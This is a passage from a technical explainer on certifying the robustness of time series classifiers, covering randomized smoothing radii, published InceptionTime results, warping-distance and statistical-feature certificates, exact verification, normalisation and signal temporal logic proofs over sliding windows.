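Using more copies hardly increases the radius. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, $p_A$ rises to 0.993 and the radius to 0.62. A radius of 2.24 with the same noise would require more than 10¹⁹ copies, all with the same label. The alternative is to add more noise, but even if all 1,000 copies agreed, σ would have to be at least 0.91, making the noise almost as large as the signal in a z-normalised series.

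If every point in a series changes by the same amount, the L2 size of the change grows with the square root of the series length. The certified radius depends only on the noise and the votes, so a longer series is harder to certify against the same change per point unless the classifier can tolerate more noise. It can tolerate more when the evidence for the label is spread over many points, because independent noise then mostly cancels out.

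Larger noise can certify a larger radius even though it changes the label of more copies. The 500-point linear classifier from earlier, with weights of ±0.01 and a margin of 0.3, is an example. The input's true L2 distance to the boundary is 1.34. With σ = 0.25, the noise almost never changes the label, yet 1,000 copies can certify a radius of only 0.62. With σ = 1, about 91% of copies keep the label, and the certified radius is about 1.2. If the label depended on a short spike instead, noise of that size could hide the spike.

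### Certified results for InceptionTime

Dong, Li and colleagues at the University of Adelaide (2024) ran the most direct test on time series classifiers. In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, they found that ordinary smoothing gave weak guarantees on some datasets, and they tried to improve the votes it relies on.

Their method trains one network on noisy series in which a random mask sets about 10% of the points to zero. At prediction time, it applies five fixed masks to each noisy copy and averages the network's outputs to get that copy's vote. With 1,000 noisy copies, classifying one series takes 5,000 runs of the network. If each run takes a millisecond and the runs happen one after another, a prediction takes five seconds.

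Averaging makes the margin vary less across noisy copies. Suppose the margin has a mean and standard deviation of 1, so it is positive for 84% of copies. If the outputs under different masks have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five of them reduces the variance by 40%. The margin is then positive for 90% of copies, and the radius grows by about 29%.

The table gives some of the InceptionTime results for ordinary smoothing and for the version that masks individual points.

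| Dataset | Noise σ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, masked | Average radius, ordinary | Average radius, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration, 166 points | 0.1 | 82.1% | 76.4% | 0.144 | 0.156 |
| ChlorineConcentration, 166 points | 0.4 | 59.5% | 58.5% | 0.243 | 0.532 |
| ChlorineConcentration, 166 points | 1.6 | 54.8% | 54.9% | 3.228 | 3.265 |
| CricketX, 300 points | 0.1 | 82.3% | 83.6% | 0.230 | 0.240 |
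| CricketX, 300 points | 0.4 | 83.1% | 84.4% | 0.814 | 0.862 |
| CricketX, 300 points | 1.6 | 78.5% | 75.4% | 2.078 | 2.189 |

Smoothing works surprisingly well on CricketX, one of the umpire-signal datasets. A change of 0.1 at all 300 points has an L2 size of 1.73, and the average radius at the highest noise level is larger than that, though this much noise lowers accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The evidence for each gesture is probably spread across much of the recording, as in the linear example.

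On ChlorineConcentration, by contrast, the radius becomes large only when accuracy has fallen to about 55%. All the methods and network types that Dong and colleagues tested had accuracies between 53.7% and 55.1% at that noise level, which suggests that they were giving most series the same label. A classifier that always gives the same label has an unlimited radius, but it is useless because it cannot tell the classes apart.

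There may be little room for improvement on ChlorineConcentration. Belkhouja and Doppa found series from different classes in this dataset within an L2 distance of 0.3 of each other. Any classifier that labels both series in such a pair correctly must have a boundary between them, so at least one has a true radius of 0.15 or less, however good the smoothing.

The average radius should be interpreted carefully even on CricketX. At σ = 0.1, no average in the study exceeds 0.248, which is probably close to the largest radius that 1,000 noisy copies can certify. If misclassified series counted as zero, an accuracy of 83.6% would limit the average to about 0.21, but the study reports 0.240. The averages must therefore either include the radii of wrong predictions or leave those series out. Certified accuracy at a chosen radius is a better basis for approval. On ChlorineConcentration, certified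 accuracy fell more slowly for the masked networks than for the others as the radius increased.

The researchers also used a bound based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, instead of the formula above. With $p_A$ = 0.9, $p_B$ = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, their bound gives a radius of 0.26, while the formula gives 0.32. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, likewise describes the worst-case derivation as the most effective one available. Recalculating the radii from the same votes could therefore improve the published figures.

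Attacks showed a similar difference between the datasets. With σ = 0.4 and an L2 limit of 0.25, PGD succeeded on 98% of ChlorineConcentration series against an undefended network, 55% against ordinary smoothing and 24% against masked smoothing. At a limit of 1.0, it succeeded on 84% against masked smoothing. On CricketX at the same limit, it succeeded on 67% against the undefended network, 32% against ordinary smoothing and 33% against masked smoothing, so masking did not help there. An ensemble of five separately trained networks had the lowest attack success rate, 25%, but took about five times as long to train.

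### Certificates for shifts in time

An L2 certificate of 0.32 doesn't cover a one-sample delay that changes the recording by more than 0.32 in L2 distance. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) derives a radius in dynamic time warping distance for anomaly detectors. These detectors flag a window when its score exceeds a threshold, so the method smooths with a percentile of the scores instead of a vote count.

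One method first uses smoothing to certify an L2 radius $r$, then draws an envelope around the series from the highest and lowest values within a few samples of each point. The distance from an altered series to this envelope is a lower bound on its warping distance from the original.

Let $E$ be the L2 size of the largest change that stays inside the envelope. An altered series at warping distance $e$ is at most $E + e$ from the original in L2, so the certificate holds for warping distances up to $r - E$. Liu and colleagues give a larger value,

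$$\sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - E^2} - M,$$

where $M$ is the largest room for movement inside the envelope at any single point. With $r$ = 1.5, $E$ = 1 and $M$ = 0.2, their formula gives 0.94 and the simpler argument gives 0.5. The published value would be right if the series could leave the envelope at only one point, but it can leave at many points at once. A user should rely on $r - E$ unless a better argument supports the larger figure.

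Either way, the method gives a certificate only if $r$ exceeds $E$. If neighbouring values in a 500-point series typically differ by 0.1, $E$ is at least about 2.24 even when the envelope allows shifts of only one sample. Few of the L2 radii above are that large. The method improved detection under warping attacks by up to 18.7% in F1 score compared with L2-certified defences, but this result doesn't prove that a prediction cannot change.

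### Limits on statistical features

TSA-STAT, the method that Belkhouja and Doppa propose, defines a small change by its effect on summary statistics. An altered series $X'$ is allowed if

$$|S_i(X') - S_i(X)| \le \varepsilon_i$$

for every chosen statistic $S_i$ in every channel. The experiments limit the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either skewness or kurtosis. Skewness measures how lopsided the values are, and kurtosis how extreme the rarest ones are. An attack then searches for a transformation of the series that keeps these statistics nearly constant and produces a chosen wrong label.

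None of these statistics depends on the order of the values, so reversing or shuffling a recording leaves them all unchanged. The limits can therefore allow series that look nothing like the original, although the researchers found that their own attack usually produced series close to it.

The certificate covers less than the attack. The main theorem concerns the mean, and a lemma uses it to derive bounds for other statistics. To certify a series, the algorithm classifies thousands of copies with zero-mean Gaussian noise and thousands more with noise that has a nonzero mean. If the majority labels of the two sets differ, the algorithm does not certify the series. Otherwise, it computes a bound δ on the shift in the mean.

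The paper claims that the label is then the same for any series whose channel means differ from the original's by at most δ. This can't be right, because every z-normalised series has a mean of zero, so certifying one would mean that the classifier gives them all the same label. At most, the argument covers adding a constant offset to a channel when the prediction is the majority label under noise. A pipeline that normalises each window removes such an offset anyway.

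The size of the bound is also doubtful. The printed formula uses the noise covariance where the divergence between two Gaussian distributions has its inverse, so the bound shrinks as the noise grows, and its units don't match those of a mean. The algorithm also uses the observed label frequencies without confidence limits. On WISDM, the paper reports a bound of at least 1 for about 28% of the test series. Anyone who wants to use that figure should first rederive the formula.

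### Interval bounds and exact verification

Smoothing treats the network as a black box. Other methods use the network's weights to calculate what it can output, and give a proof without sampling. A single ReLU is enough to show how. Suppose a measurement $x$ is 0.3, the budget is 0.1, and the margin is

$$m = x - h, \qquad h = \max(0,\ 2x - 0.5).$$

**Interval bounds.** The input lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so $2x - 0.5$ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and $h$ between 0 and 0.3. Subtracting the largest $h$ from the smallest $x$ gives a lower limit of −0.1 for the margin. The limit is negative, so the result is inconclusive. The calculation combines $x$ = 0.2 with $h$ = 0.3, but $h$ reaches 0.3 only when $x$ is 0.4.

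**Linear bounds.** A tighter method tracks how $h$ depends on $x$. Over this range, $h$ is at most $1.5x - 0.3$, so the margin is at least $0.3 - 0.5x$. At $x = 0.4$ this lower bound is 0.1, which proves that the label cannot change.

Exact verification splits the problem at $x$ = 0.25, where the ReLU switches on. Below that point, the margin is $x$, which is at least 0.2. Above it, the margin is $0.5 - x$, which is at least 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so no perturbation within the budget can change the label. If the budget were 0.25, $x$ could reach 0.55, where the margin is −0.05, and the method would return this $x$ as a counterexample.

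Splitting one ReLU into its on and off cases takes little computation, but each ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number of combinations to check. Ten of them give 1,024 combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. The network that CERN uses to align its crystals is small by modern standards, but it has 416 filters working on 630 time points, or 262,080 ReLUs for each window. Solvers can rule out many combinations together, but Fink and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

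Bounds need far less computation but loosen as errors accumulate from layer to layer. Results also depend heavily on the method. Varghese et al. (2026), who verify networks for video, report certified accuracy up to 1.7 times that of earlier methods for the same perturbation limits.

Exact tools can also run out of time. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) uses Marabou to check two networks that classify anomalies from histograms. Marabou is an exact verifier that returns a guarantee, a counterexample or no conclusion. The proofs start from the histograms, so they don't cover the software that produces them from the original data.

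Some work deals directly with time series. *NNV3* (2026), a paper on a verification toolkit, cites a method by Pal, Lopez and Johnson for series of varying length. The method describes the possible values with star sets, which use linear constraints to record how values depend on one another and so avoid the mistake in the interval example.

### Why normalisation gets in the way

A proof about the deployed classifier has to include z-normalisation. Subtracting the mean is easy to include because it is a weighted sum, but dividing by the standard deviation is harder because it involves squares, a square root and a divisor that changes with the input.

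If each value in the raw series 1, 2, 3, 4 can change by up to 0.1, the first normalised value, originally −1.34, can range only from about −1.43 to −1.25. Even before the first convolution, interval arithmetic gives a range more than four times as wide, from −1.80 to −1.00, because it treats the value, the mean and the standard deviation as independent when all three depend on the same measurements.

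Fink and colleagues built normalisation into their model, which was enough to run gradient attacks. They did not attempt a formal proof, which would require a verification tool with a rule for bounding each operation, including normalisation. Fixing the mean and standard deviation at their original values would remove this difficulty, but the proof would then apply to a different pipeline.

Smoothing can avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds whatever processing follows the noise. The engineer with the pump sensor could therefore add noise to the raw recording and treat normalisation, padding and the network as one classifier. The certified radius would then be in metres per second squared.

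Her RMS limits for floor vibration and electronic noise allow a total L2 change of about 1.63 m/s² across the two channels. Even if the network classified all 1,000 noisy copies the same way, certifying a change that large would take noise with a standard deviation of 0.66 m/s². That is more than three times the signal's standard deviation at idle and larger than the 0.5 m/s² bursts that might mark early wear, so the noise would probably hide the evidence the network needs.

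### Proofs about a run of predictions

Ruling out a long run of errors, like the one in the CERN scan, requires a proof about the whole sequence of windows. RWTH Aachen's *Paper at RExAI 2026* announces a workshop paper on this problem by Xaver Fink, Borja Fernandez Adiego and Joost-Pieter Katoen. The paper considers sliding-window classifiers under adversarial perturbations and states the requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for conditions on signals over time. The announcement gives no results, so it is not evidence that such proofs are feasible for the CERN network.

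An invented requirement shows how STL works. Let $m_i$ be the score for "channeling" in window $i$ minus the highest other score. The formula

$$\mathbf{G}_{[1,3]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(m_i > 0)$$

means that for each starting window from 1 to 3, at least one of the three windows beginning there must have the label "channeling". $\mathbf{G}$ stands for "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually". The requirement tolerates two wrong windows in a row but not three.

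STL also measures by how much a signal meets the requirement, taking a maximum for "eventually" and a minimum for "always". If the five margins are 0.4, −0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the maxima for the three starting points are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest of these, 0.1, is positive, so the scan passes even though two windows are wrong. A robustness proof must show that this number stays positive for every allowed change to the scan.

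Checking each window separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose window 2 fails only if sample 300 rises, and window 3 fails only if the same sample falls. Each window is vulnerable, but no single disturbance can make both fail. A proof about the sequence therefore has to use one set of changes for all the windows. For the 16 windows that Fink and colleagues attacked together, the proof would have to handle 16 linked copies of the network with about 4.2 million ReLUs, each copy with its own normalisation. Fink and colleagues also show that proving a run of errors cannot be extended is at least as hard as proving a single window safe.

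Average performance is easier to guarantee. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) derives a guarantee for a model's average performance over a stream of any length, and tests it on speech detection and human activity recognition. For crystal alignment, an average leaves out what matters most to the operator, because a guarantee of 95% accuracy over 1,000 windows would still allow 50 wrong windows in a row.
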